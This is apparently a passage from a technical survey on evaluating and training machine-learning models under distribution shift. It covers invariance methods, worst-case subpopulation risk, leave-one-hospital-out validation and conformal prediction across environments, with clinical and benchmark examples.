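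The number of training environments could affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Networks trained on the motors' first three operating conditions scored between 71% and 84% in the fourth. Training on a single condition lowered accuracy for every method. In the hardest cases, such as training on the first condition and testing on the fourth, accuracy fell to between 2% and 18%.

Dong and colleagues also tried general models that link images to text, without training them on either action task. One version of CLIP scored 91.1% on the people, animals and cartoon figures, 20 points above the best specially trained network. Its training data came from the web and probably contained plenty of cartoons, so this may hardly be a shift for CLIP. On the kitchen task, the best general model scored 39.7%, well below ERM. These models are fairly small and old by the standards of late 2026, and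 current ones may do better.

### No shared test with function extrapolation

None of these studies compares IRM or REx with engression or any other form of function extrapolation on the same task. The 590 real-data tasks on which Shen and Meinshausen tested engression each have a single training environment, and IRM and REx need at least two. The image benchmarks have several environments, but their labels are classes and they have no numerical input that a test could extend beyond its training range.

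A fair comparison would need both a misleading input that varies between environments and test data outside the training range. Researchers could use electricity records from several cities that differ in such an input, and hold out all days above a certain temperature. NILE, which combines an invariance condition with linear extrapolation, would be the obvious third method to include. Until someone runs such a test, the choice between the two families has to depend on which assumption fits the deployment.

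### Accuracy on the line

The benchmark results have a simple reading: build a model that does well on ordinary test data, and it will do well elsewhere too. The main evidence for this is the tendency, mentioned earlier, of models with higher in-distribution accuracy to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. Researchers call it accuracy on the line, because a plot of the two accuracies often comes close to a rising straight line. Salaudeen and colleagues use a formal version from earlier work, which requires that for every model

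|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε,

where a is a constant and ε is small. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 84% to 98% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 84%. With a positive a, better models in distribution are also better out of distribution. With a negative a, they are worse.

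Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the rising line to the benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a spurious feature harmful, so testing on them can't show the benefit of avoiding it. Many other people have taken the line to mean that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

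For example, suppose a model trained on Colored MNIST classifies a randomly chosen share t of the images by colour and the rest by shape. Colour is right on 85% of the training images and shape on 75%, so the model's in-distribution accuracy is 75 + 10t percent. In a new environment where colour agrees with the label in q percent of cases, its accuracy is 75 + (q − 75)t percent.

- If q is 80, this equals 75 + 5t. The models that rely most on colour are the best in both places, and the line rises.
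- If q is 10, it equals 75 − 65t. The models that rely most on colour are now the worst, and the line falls.

The break-even point is q = 75. A benchmark with q = 80 has a spurious feature and a genuine shift, but removing the feature can only lower accuracy on that benchmark. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They show that a strong positive correlation should not appear under these conditions, yet most leading benchmarks have one.

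A rising line does not prove that a shift is harmless, however, because models also differ in general skill. Suppose every model follows colour on 20% of images, but some read shapes correctly 60% of the time and others 75%. Accuracy then ranges from 65% to 77% in training and from 50% to 62% in an environment with q = 10. The models fall exactly on a rising line, although each loses 15 points because it sometimes follows colour. The correlation is a useful warning about a benchmark, but researchers still have to work out what changes between its environments.

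### Subsets where better models do worse

An average over a whole test set can hide images on which the line falls. OODSelect, the method behind the chest X-ray result mentioned earlier, searches for them in three steps:

1. Train many models of different designs on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which of the shifted test images each model classifies correctly.
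3. For a given subset size, search for the images that make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from another institution. Across all of these images, the correlation between accuracy on the training collections and accuracy at the new institution is 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, it is −0.60, though their full table of results gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. The strength and sign of the correlation depend on how many images are selected. The table gives −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.02 for 60,000.

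Other datasets have much smaller subsets with a clearly negative correlation, about a quarter of the camera-trap images and 6% of the sketches in PACS. The small share in PACS fits the view that it contains mostly diversity shift.

This result could be an artifact of how the researchers picked the images. Their main safeguard was to hold out models. They used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose among selections and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. The pattern persisted in new models, even those from different architecture families, although it became weaker. This suggests that it was not a coincidence among the models used for selection. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so small samples do not explain the result either.

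The experiment used the same X-rays for the selection and the final correlation, with no images held out, so the result describes a particular set of images. A hospital cannot use it to estimate what share of next year's patients will belong to such a set, or to recognise them.

The size of the subset also needs careful interpretation, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose all models are right on 50,000 of the 55,000 images, and on the other 5,000 accuracy falls from 60% for the weakest model to 50% for the strongest. Accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 96.4% to 95.5%, but the correlation can be −1. A strongly negative correlation on 77% of the images therefore doesn't imply that better models do worse on most of those images.

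Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model gives the true answer more often and so scores lower on mislabelled images. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation by showing that the correlation is near zero for the images the models most often misclassify. But an image that every model gets wrong can't produce a correlation in either direction, so this check does not rule out a group of mislabelled images on which only some models are marked wrong.

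The correlation can also depend on a few unusual models. For one of the two hospitals in the tissue-slide data, the correlation is −0.62 on 60,000 selected images, but the correlation between the models' ranks, which outliers affect much less, is +0.28. On the X-rays, both correlations are negative up to 55,000 images.

The patients' records provide the most useful evidence for an operator. In the selected X-rays, 68% of patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A hospital can look up new patients' recorded conditions, so it can check this finding on images that were not used in the search.

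## Stating the possible shifts and computing the worst case

A benchmark tests models on shifts that its designers chose. A hospital that wants to deploy a particular model needs to know about changes that could happen at that hospital, so its test should begin with a list of them. Many of these changes only make familiar kinds of cases more or less common, and the evaluator can estimate a worst case for those changes from existing labelled data.

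### Listing what may change

Take a model that predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. A mechanism is the process that produces one of these variables from the others. Age influences disease, age and disease influence whether the doctor orders a test, and disease influences the result. For each mechanism, the evaluator asks what could change it, what would stay the same, and whether the change would extend the support:

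| Possible change | What changes | What stays fixed | Does it extend the support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital admits older patients | Ages | Disease rate at each age, testing habits, results | Only if some ages are new |
| Doctors order more tests | Chance of a test for a given patient | Patients, results | Not if doctors already tested some patients of every kind |
| The laboratory buys an analyser with a different scale | Result for a given patient | Patients, testing habits | Yes, if some readings fall outside the old range |
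| Intensive care starts using a model built for the emergency department | Patients and treatments | Perhaps very little | Yes |

The last row follows a warning in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) that some events in intensive care cannot occur in an emergency department, so data from that department can't show how a model will handle them.

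People who know the hospital have to supply some of the rows, and no one can know that the list is complete. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends combining an analysis of how the data vary with a top-down analysis of where the system will operate, and warns that it is hard to anticipate how novelty will arise.

How the evaluator divides the data into mechanisms also matters. A new testing policy changes the chance of a test for patients of a given age and disease status. If the evaluator instead changes the testing rate for each disease status and holds fixed the age distributions of tested and untested patients, the calculation will change the overall age distribution of the hospital's patients, which no testing policy can do. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*,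 point out that the evaluator can still compute a worst case for such a shift, but the shift doesn't correspond to any real change in the hospital.

### The worst subpopulation

Suppose the model is wrong on 10 of 100 test cases. Any 50 of those cases contain at most 10 errors, so the worst half has an error rate of at most 20%. By the same arithmetic, the worst quarter can reach 40% and the worst tenth 100%. Apart from sampling error in the original 10%, the 20% limit applies to every future population in which no kind of case is more than twice as common as in the test data.

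This limit follows from the test score alone, and it is pessimistic. The worst half contains every patient the model got wrong, whereas a real change in the population usually works through attributes such as age or diagnosis. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, therefore average the loss over patients with the same attributes Z before looking for the worst ones. They compute

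W_α = the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases where μ(Z) is highest,

where μ(Z) is the model's expected loss for patients with attributes Z. The assumption is that μ(Z) itself stays fixed and only the mix of patients changes. Suppose five equally large age groups have error rates of 2%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 24%, which again average 10%. The worst half consists of the two worst groups and half of the next one, and its error rate is 16%.

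Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the data that comes from a group the operator wants to protect. In a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they use α = 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the data. The operator can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that meets it. In the age example, if a loss of 18% is acceptable, the smallest α is 40%, so the model has an acceptable loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of the data.

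If the groups are known, limiting how far their shares can move may give a tighter bound on the worst case. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) bounds the change in risk by the size of the shift in shares times the range of risks across groups. If error rates range from 2% to 24% across age groups, and a tenth of all patients move from some groups to others, the overall error rate can rise by at most 0.1 × (24 − 2), or 2.2 percentage points.

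With many attributes, the evaluator sees only one loss per patient, so a second model has to estimate μ(Z), and it may smooth over high losses in rare groups. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the estimated worst-case loss can then be too low when α is small. Both they and Li and colleagues add a correction for the second model's errors. However, Li and colleagues report important mistakes in Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof, so there is reason for some caution about the confidence intervals based on it.

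Subbaswamy and colleagues find the subpopulation on which a model performs worst when one mechanism at a time is allowed to change. The evaluator chooses which variables stay fixed and which may change. Every permitted subpopulation must have the same distribution of the fixed variables as the full data. The researchers tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let decisions to order laboratory tests change.

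The model was trained on emergency records from Hospital A, where doctors ordered the tests for 11% of patients. Hospital B had similar patients but a testing rate of 23%. Using 10,000 held-out patients from Hospital A, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the worst subpopulation containing 39% of the data also had a 23% testing rate. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at Hospital B.

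This is a good result for a method that used nothing from Hospital B except its testing rate. But an operator preparing for unknown hospitals won't know that rate and will have to guess how high it could go. The two hospitals also belong to the same network. And high accuracy is easy to reach here, because only 2.1% of Hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

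A worst subpopulation is more useful when the evaluator can describe who is in it. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who does not. The score was 0.986 across 60,998 hospital stays and 0.919 on the worst 5%. They then used a rule-learning algorithm to describe the worst 10% by diagnoses and admission details, which produced 13 subgroups. The lowest score was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the subgroups combine several characteristics, so checking one at a time would have missed them.

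### An implausible worst case

Even with some variables held fixed, the worst subpopulation can correspond to a hospital that could not exist. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, half of all patients have a disease, and doctors order a test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model treats a test order as evidence of disease, and its accuracy is 75%.

If we hold the disease rate fixed, the worst subpopulation at any size below 27% consists entirely of healthy patients who had a test and sick patients who did not. It represents a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. In this example, a model required to work on any 20% of patients must therefore work at such a hospital. By the formulas of Thams and colleagues, doctors test healthy patients more often than sick ones even in the worst half of the data (54% versus 46%).

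Their alternative is to specify directly how a named mechanism may change. For a testing rate p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The new log-odds are the old ones plus δ₀ + δ₁·Y, where Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. δ₀ therefore changes testing for everybody, and δ₁ adds a further change for the sick. The quantity to compute is the model's highest risk over the permitted values of δ₀ and δ₁, assuming that every other mechanism stays fixed. Thams and colleagues narrowed the permitted values in steps:

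| Permitted change in testing | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Testing as before | 75% |
| Any values of δ₀ and δ₁ | Doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, with the overall testing rate falling by at most 20 percentage points | Doctors test fewer patients of both kinds | 69% |

The model is the same in every row, so its worst-case accuracy means little unless the evaluator states which shifts they allowed.

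Thams and colleagues suggest showing each worst case to experts in the field, together with the model's loss, and tightening the limits if the scenario is unrealistic. This removes absurd scenarios, but it also lets a developer keep tightening the limits until the loss looks acceptable. It would be safer for the experts to judge each scenario before they see the loss.

### Computing the effect of a named shift

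The evaluator can calculate the risk under one specified shift by reweighting the old data. If the testing rate for healthy patients doubles from 27% to 54%, each tested healthy patient is weighted by 2 and each untested healthy patient by 0.46/0.73 ≈ 0.63. The weighted average of the losses is the new risk.

Finding the worst shift is harder when there are many parameters, and large weights make the estimates erratic. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near δ = 0 by a quadratic function of δ. They can estimate its coefficients from the original data and find its maximum quickly.

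They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. Thirty-one parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick appeared in people of a given age and gender. Because the faces were artificial, the researchers could generate new ones under any shift and check the predictions. With a tight limit on the size of δ, the shift they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, averaged over 100 repetitions. The quadratic method predicted 86.3%. In one typical repetition, none of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much.

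The approximation became poor when they made the limit five times larger. The quadratic method predicted an accuracy of 46.6% under the shift it had found, but the true accuracy was 64.8%. Reweighting estimated 62.5% for the same shift, which was much closer. So it makes sense to find a shift with the quadratic method and then evaluate it by reweighting.

Neither step guarantees that the shift is the worst one. At the larger limit, a search based on reweighting found a shift under which the model's true accuracy was 59.6%, about five points lower than under the quadratic method's shift. Unless the evaluator can prove that the search reached the maximum, the result is only an example of a harmful shift, not a bound on the risk.

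The method also requires a record of every attribute whose mechanism changes. It can model a change in how often people wear lipstick, but not in how a face with lipstick looks in the image, so it doesn't cover a switch to a new camera. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result gives false confidence if the specified shifts leave out important real ones.

### The smallest change that does a given amount of damage

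An operator who can't say how large a shift to expect may still know what error rate would be unacceptable. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) computes the smallest change to the data that would cause that error rate. The change can give some cases more weight or alter a case's inputs while keeping its label. The evaluator chooses how much each kind of change counts toward the total size.

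In their toy example, a classifier is wrong on 1% of 200 points, and the unacceptable error rate is 30%. If only reweighting is allowed, the two misclassified points must together carry 30% of the total weight, so each counts 30 times as much as before. With one of the two standard measures of reweighting that they use, the cost of raising an error rate from e to r is, up to a constant factor,

r · ln(r/e) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − e)).

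This is 0.78 for a model that starts at 1% error and 0.15 for one that starts at 10%. The formula uses nothing about the model except its error rate, so this version can't distinguish two models with equal test scores.

Allowing altered inputs makes the measure more informative, because it then depends on how far the correctly classified cases are from being misclassified. Blanchet and colleagues used this version to look for sensitive inputs in a small neural network that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. They set the unacceptable error rate at 40% and allowed changes to only one input at a time. The indicator for American Indian was among the five most sensitive inputs. The network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Retraining it to withstand changes in that one indicator raised the worst group's accuracy more than the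 other training methods they tried.

The cost has no natural unit, and we cannot tell from the number alone how likely a change of that size is, so it is better for comparing models or inputs than for deciding whether one model is safe. The comparison can also depend on the costs assigned to altering inputs and to reweighting cases. In the income task, a network trained on altered inputs was the most stable when altering inputs had a low cost, while one trained to emphasise high-loss cases was the most stable when reweighting had a low cost.

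An evaluator can alter inputs so that they fall outside the training support, but must then assume what the correct labels are. If the evaluator slightly blurs a photo of a cow, keeping the label "cow" is reasonable. But if the evaluator changes a 30 °C day in the electricity records to 38 °C and keeps the same demand, the label is probably wrong. The National Academies add that real changes, such as different weather, often can't be described as simple alterations of an image.

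### Bounds from a causal diagram

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, combine data from several environments with a diagram that shows causes and effects and marks which mechanisms may differ between each of these environments and the new one. They compute the highest risk in the new environment over all causal models that fit the diagram and reproduce the known data. The evaluator doesn't have to specify how far or in what way a marked mechanism can change. The diagram can include hidden factors that influence several variables at once.

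They applied this to Colored MNIST, marking only the mechanism that assigns colours:

| Classifier | Estimated worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group DRO | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Network that sees only grey images | 25% |

A classifier that uses only colour could be wrong every time, because the new environment may give every digit the misleading colour. The grey-image network stays at 25% error because changes in colour can't affect it. The IRM network is less accurate than guessing in the worst case, so it evidently still relied on colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues repeatedly generated the worst environment and retrained on it, which produced a classifier with a worst-case error of about 25%. They note that the comparison with the other methods isn't direct, because their own training used the diagram.

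Their theorems guarantee an upper bound if the data are unlimited, the diagram is correct, and the calculation reaches the true maximum. For large problems, they search for that maximum with neural networks, and the search may stop before reaching it. In one of their simulations, a classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in the two known environments, and the search found a worst case of 90%. The true worst case is arbitrarily close to 100%, because the classifier relies on a noisy reading of a hidden factor and is wrong exactly when the reading is wrong, and the diagram puts no limit on how often that happens.

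Hidden factors are one reason to compute a bound instead of a single prediction. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a simple case where the function that produces the label is the same in both environments, but a hidden factor prevents us from working out the new P(Y | X) from the old data. We can still find a set of distributions that contains the right one, and choose a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that set.

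*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) allows unmarked mechanisms to be perturbed, whereas earlier work requires them to stay exactly the same. It gives intervals for the effects of interventions, such as a new treatment, but does not bound a predictor's risk.

### Fixed mechanisms and the limits of reweighting

Like invariance-based training, these calculations require something to stay fixed while the rest changes. IRM tries to discover stable relations from the training environments, whereas here the evaluator states them in advance. Leaving out one environment at a time can later expose some mistakes in the relations the evaluator stated.

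Testers who state which mechanisms are fixed can approve models that are not invariant predictors. A model that relies on test orders may be acceptable if testing rates can change only a little. Even an effect of the label can be useful if the mechanism that produces it is stable. In the same simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier that used only such an effect had error rates of 3% and 5% in the known environments and 4% in a new one. A classifier that used only the direct causes had an error rate of 20% in all three environments.

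Data from the training environments may be too limited to determine the worst case, even when the evaluator knows the form of the shift. For example, if hospitals differ only in their testing rates, comparing them gives no information about the effect of a new analyser. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models in which the new environment can also shift in directions that the training environments never did. The benefit of invariance-based methods falls sharply in this setting, and the gap between their results and the best achievable result grows as the shifts become stronger and more of them are in unseen directions.

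Reweighting also can't show what a model does outside the support, where there are no old cases to reweight. Thams and colleagues prove that all their shifted distributions have the same support as the original, and Jalaldoust and colleagues assume that every combination of values has positive probability in every environment. Two electricity demand models that agree on every recorded day therefore get the same worst case, however much they differ at 38 °C. To tell them apart, the evaluator must either get measurements from hotter days or retrain each model without the hottest recorded days and test it on those days.

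## Testing on environments left out of training

A worst-case calculation covers only the changes that the evaluator listed. Hospitals, cameras and regions differ in many ways that nobody has listed. An evaluator can use these differences by leaving one environment out of training and then testing the model on it. The test works for any training method, including empirical risk minimization (ERM).

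For five hospitals, the procedure is:

1. Set one hospital aside and build a model from the data of the other four.
2. Measure the model's risk at the hospital left out.
3. Do the same for each of the other hospitals, which gives five models and five scores.
4. Report all five scores, then build the model for release from the data of all five hospitals.

Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, step 1 should repeat everything the developers do to build the model on the full data. If they choose the inputs or fill in missing values using data from all five hospitals, information about the left-out hospital leaks into the test. *An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls* follows this plan with five hospitals.

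Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared the procedure with ordinary cross-validation, which pools the sources and splits the data at random. They had 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources. Using four sources, they estimated how well a model would recognise heart conditions at the fifth, then trained it on all four and checked. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The table shows the estimated AUC minus the actual one, over the five choices of the fifth source:

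| Model | Random split, mean error | Source left out, mean error | Random split, standard deviation | Source left out, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

Random splitting overestimated every model's performance. Leaving out sources gave mean errors near zero, but the experiment's design almost guarantees this. Each source takes a turn as the fifth, so the estimates and the actual scores, averaged over all turns, cover the same five sources. They differ only because the estimates come from models trained on three sources and the actual scores from models trained on four. The small mean errors therefore show that a fourth training source added little to the scores.

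The standard deviations matter more to a hospital about to install the model. For the residual network, the estimate was typically off by about 0.14, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A mean over the left-out sources hides this spread, so the evaluator should report the score for each one.

The drop in performance at new hospitals also varies between tasks. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify respiratory infections from routine records at seven hospitals in Sichuan. Their main score, which penalises both missed infections and false alarms, was 0.155 on a random split and averaged 0.107 at left-out hospitals, a drop of 31%. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, by contrast,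 a model that predicts death had an AUC of 0.769 on the data used to fit it and 0.753 at left-out hospitals.

Testing a model at one outside hospital is not enough, because the result can depend heavily on which validation data the evaluators choose, according to *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*.

### Choosing the environments

The left-out unit should be whatever will be new after release. *Developing clinical prediction models* lists studies, hospitals, general practices and countries as possible units. Leaving out individual patients tests a model on new patients at hospitals already in the training data. If all the data come from one country, leaving out hospitals doesn't test the model on a new country. As in invariant causal prediction, the evaluator should avoid splitting the data by an effect of the label, such as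 length of stay.

Evaluators can easily overcount environments. Leinonen and colleagues merged databases from the same place, which left five sources. Three of these are Chinese and supply over 70% of the recordings, so the five sources provide far fewer than five independent tests of how a model performs in a new country.

To check that the sources differed, a network was trained to identify the source of each recording. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always naming the largest source. This shows that leaving out a source makes the test inputs differ from the training inputs, but it doesn't show that the difference affects diagnosis. If such a classifier did no better than guessing, leaving out a source would be much like a random split.

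With two or three hospitals, the scores can be too pessimistic, because leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

### Tuning without the left-out environment

If developers try 20 settings and report the best score at the left-out hospital, they have used that hospital's data to choose the model, so the score is too optimistic. Nested testing avoids this. For each left-out hospital, the developers choose settings by leaving out each of the other four in turn, and only then measure the score at the original left-out hospital.

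Nested testing requires many training runs. With five hospitals and 20 settings, developers need 200 runs with two hospitals left out and 100 with one left out, plus one run for the released model. Nested testing also doesn't guarantee good settings, as the 10% accuracy on reversed colours in DomainBed showed, but the outer test reveals a bad choice.

### When retraining is too costly

The five scores come from five different models, none of which is the one to be released. If the developers cannot afford to retrain a large model even once, they can collect labelled data from environments not used in its training and run the finished model on that data. This tests the model that will be released, but it requires new data, and if the model was trained on much of the web, it may be hard to show that an environment is new.

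Another option is to resample existing test data. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study shifts in which the sources stay the same but the link between source and label changes. Suppose one clinic deliberately collects notes from patients who misuse drugs, then switches to routine collection. A model that relies on the clinic's writing style will then predict drug misuse too often.

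One study trained text classifiers on data where the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested them on sets where this ratio ranged from ten to one in the same direction to ten to one in the opposite direction. On three datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio as it shifted towards the reversed pattern (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Worst-group accuracy on the training mixture poorly predicted accuracy on the reversed mixture.

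Arithmetic explains part of this regularity. If a fixed model is right on 60% of a clinic's positive notes and 95% of its negative ones, its accuracy there is 88% when a fifth of the notes are positive and 67% when four fifths are. Resampling is therefore easy and its effects are fairly predictable, but it can't show how the model would perform on notes from a clinic outside the data.

### Checking a finished model for invariance

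Leave-out scores measure performance and do not show whether the model relies on stable relations. With labelled data from several environments, an evaluator can check three properties of a finished model:

- Equal residuals: the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.
- Equal calibration: cases with the same prediction have the same average label in every environment.
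- Equal risk: the expected loss is the same in every environment.

These checks can disagree. In the earlier linear example, X₁ is the correct rule and X₂ is an effect of the label. Each table cell gives the value in the environment with s = 1, then in the one with s = 4. The calibration values are slopes from regressing Y on the prediction.

| Rule | Residual variance | Calibration slope | Risk |
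|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| X₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.89 | 1 and 1 |
| Always 0 | 2 and 8 | No slope, mean label 0 in both | 2 and 8 |

Like the V-REx penalty, the risk check favours X₂ over the invariant X₁, so equal risk is neither necessary nor sufficient for invariance. The residual check also wrongly rejects X₁ and accepts X₂. The calibration check correctly separates X₁ from X₂, but it also passes the useless rule that always outputs 0, so the evaluator must check risk too.

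Invariance implies constant risk under some conditions. Tan and colleagues consider a predictor whose output would stay the same if a case had come from another source. Under further assumptions about what causes the label, they prove that the predictor's risk doesn't change with the link between source and label, as long as the overall frequency of each label stays fixed. If those frequencies change, the risk can easily change too. For example, a model that is wrong on 5% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones has an error rate of 6.5% where a tenth of patients are sick and 12.5% where half are.

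Calibration can vary between hospitals even when the AUC does not. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports both for hospitals left out of training. The AUC varied no more than expected by chance. Real differences between hospitals accounted for an estimated 83% of the variation in how well the average predicted risk matched the actual rate of complications. Most of that came from one hospital with few patients, so it may not indicate a general problem.

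With little data, a test will also rarely find a significant difference, even when one exists. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that limit. The evaluator should also run the checks on left-out environments. In the earlier cow example, the combined grass and sky score is equally calibrated in both training countries and fails only in a third.

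Tang and Liu (2024) proposed measuring invariance with a single number, CRIC. If cases with the same features have the same average label in environments A and B, we can calculate the average label in A by reweighting the cases in B so that their inputs match A's. CRIC sums the squared error of this calculation over all pairs of environments and divides by the same sum for ERM. ERM therefore scores 1, and lower scores are meant to indicate more invariance. On stock-market data from later years than the training data, IRMv1 scored 0.36 and V-REx 0.14. Tang and Liu acknowledge that a representation that turns every input into 0 gets a perfect score of 0.

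A more serious problem is that the estimator uses the model's own prediction in place of the average label, so it ignores the labels of the cases it evaluates. Suppose a model outputs 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and grass appears in 36% of A's photos and 60% of B's. The model's average output in A is 0.36. Reweighting B's grass photos by 0.36/0.60 also gives 0.36, whatever animals the photos show.

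The same cancellation happens for every fixed model, so with correct weights and unlimited data the estimator can't detect a spurious feature. Differences between the published scores must come from sampling noise and errors in the weights. IRMv1 and V-REx may have scored low only because their predictions varied less. Adding the labels back would make the method a form of calibration check.

"Invariance" sometimes means that a model gives the same answer when someone alters the input. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* reports a correlation of 0.90 between stability under rotation and performance on new camera-trap locations, across 30 classifiers. Measuring stability requires no labels, which makes it useful for comparing models. But a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them could also be stable, because rotating a photo doesn't change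 the colour of the grass.

### The chance that a new environment is the worst

Suppose the evaluator measures a fixed model's risk in m environments that played no part in its training, and then a new environment arrives. The environments are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Each of the m + 1 environments is then as likely as any other to have the highest risk, so the new one is worse than all the others with probability at most 1/(m + 1). (Ties for the highest risk can only lower this probability.)

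| Environments tested | Chance that the next is worse than all of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The argument doesn't depend on the model, the data or how the environments differ. More patients from the same five hospitals would make each score more precise but leave the 17% unchanged. The bound also doesn't limit how much worse the new environment can be.

An operator usually plans to use the model in more than one new environment. If n environments are new, the worst of all m + n is a new one with probability n/(m + n), again ignoring ties. If the operator tests the model in five hospitals and then installs it in ten more, the chance is two in three that it will do worse in at least one of the new hospitals than in any of the tested ones. To keep this chance to 5%, the operator would have to test the model in 190 hospitals.

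The proof requires scores from one fixed model. Leave-one-out scores come from several models, each trained with a different hospital left out, and none of them is the released model. So the 1/(m + 1) figure is only a rough guide unless the evaluator corrects for this, as the jackknife method below does.

### Prediction sets for new environments

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted label with a set or interval that contains the true label at a chosen frequency. The ordinary version requires exchangeable cases. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that conformal intervals can be invalid when the calibration data and the new cases come from different groups.

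Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, require only exchangeable environments. Their guarantee has two levels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets contain the true label for at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases in the new environment. The split conformal version has three steps:

1. Divide the environments into two groups and train a model on the first group.
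2. In each environment of the second group, find the smallest margin of error that covers a fraction 1 − α of the cases, with a small correction for sample size.
3. Sort these m margins and take the one in position (1 − δ)(m + 1), rounded up. Add and subtract it from every new prediction.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay, and at nine hospitals the 95% margins are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 15 days. For δ = 0.2, step 3 selects the eighth margin, so each interval is the prediction plus or minus 8 days. For δ = 0.1, it selects the ninth, which is the worst hospital's margin of 15 days. For δ = 0.05, it would select a tenth margin, but there are only nine, so the interval is infinitely wide. As before, the smallest usable δ is 1/(m + 1).

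For each environment, the jackknife version trains a model on all the others and finds that model's margin on the one left out, so it doesn't have to set aside half the environments. For a new case, the interval runs from the models' lowest prediction minus the selected margin to their highest prediction plus that margin. Using the extreme predictions makes the interval wide. Duchi and colleagues tried a narrower version, but it did not reach the required coverage in their experiments.

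Split conformal and the jackknife were both trained on five electrodes that measure dopamine, chosen at random from 15, and tested on the other ten. Both achieved valid coverage, but for δ below 0.33 split conformal returned the interval from 0 to 2,000, the entire range of possible values. Splitting five electrodes leaves only two or three for calibration, so the smallest δ that could give a narrower interval is a third or a quarter. The jackknife gave shorter intervals with five electrodes, but split conformal gave smaller sets of species with 50 camera traps for training and 169 for testing.

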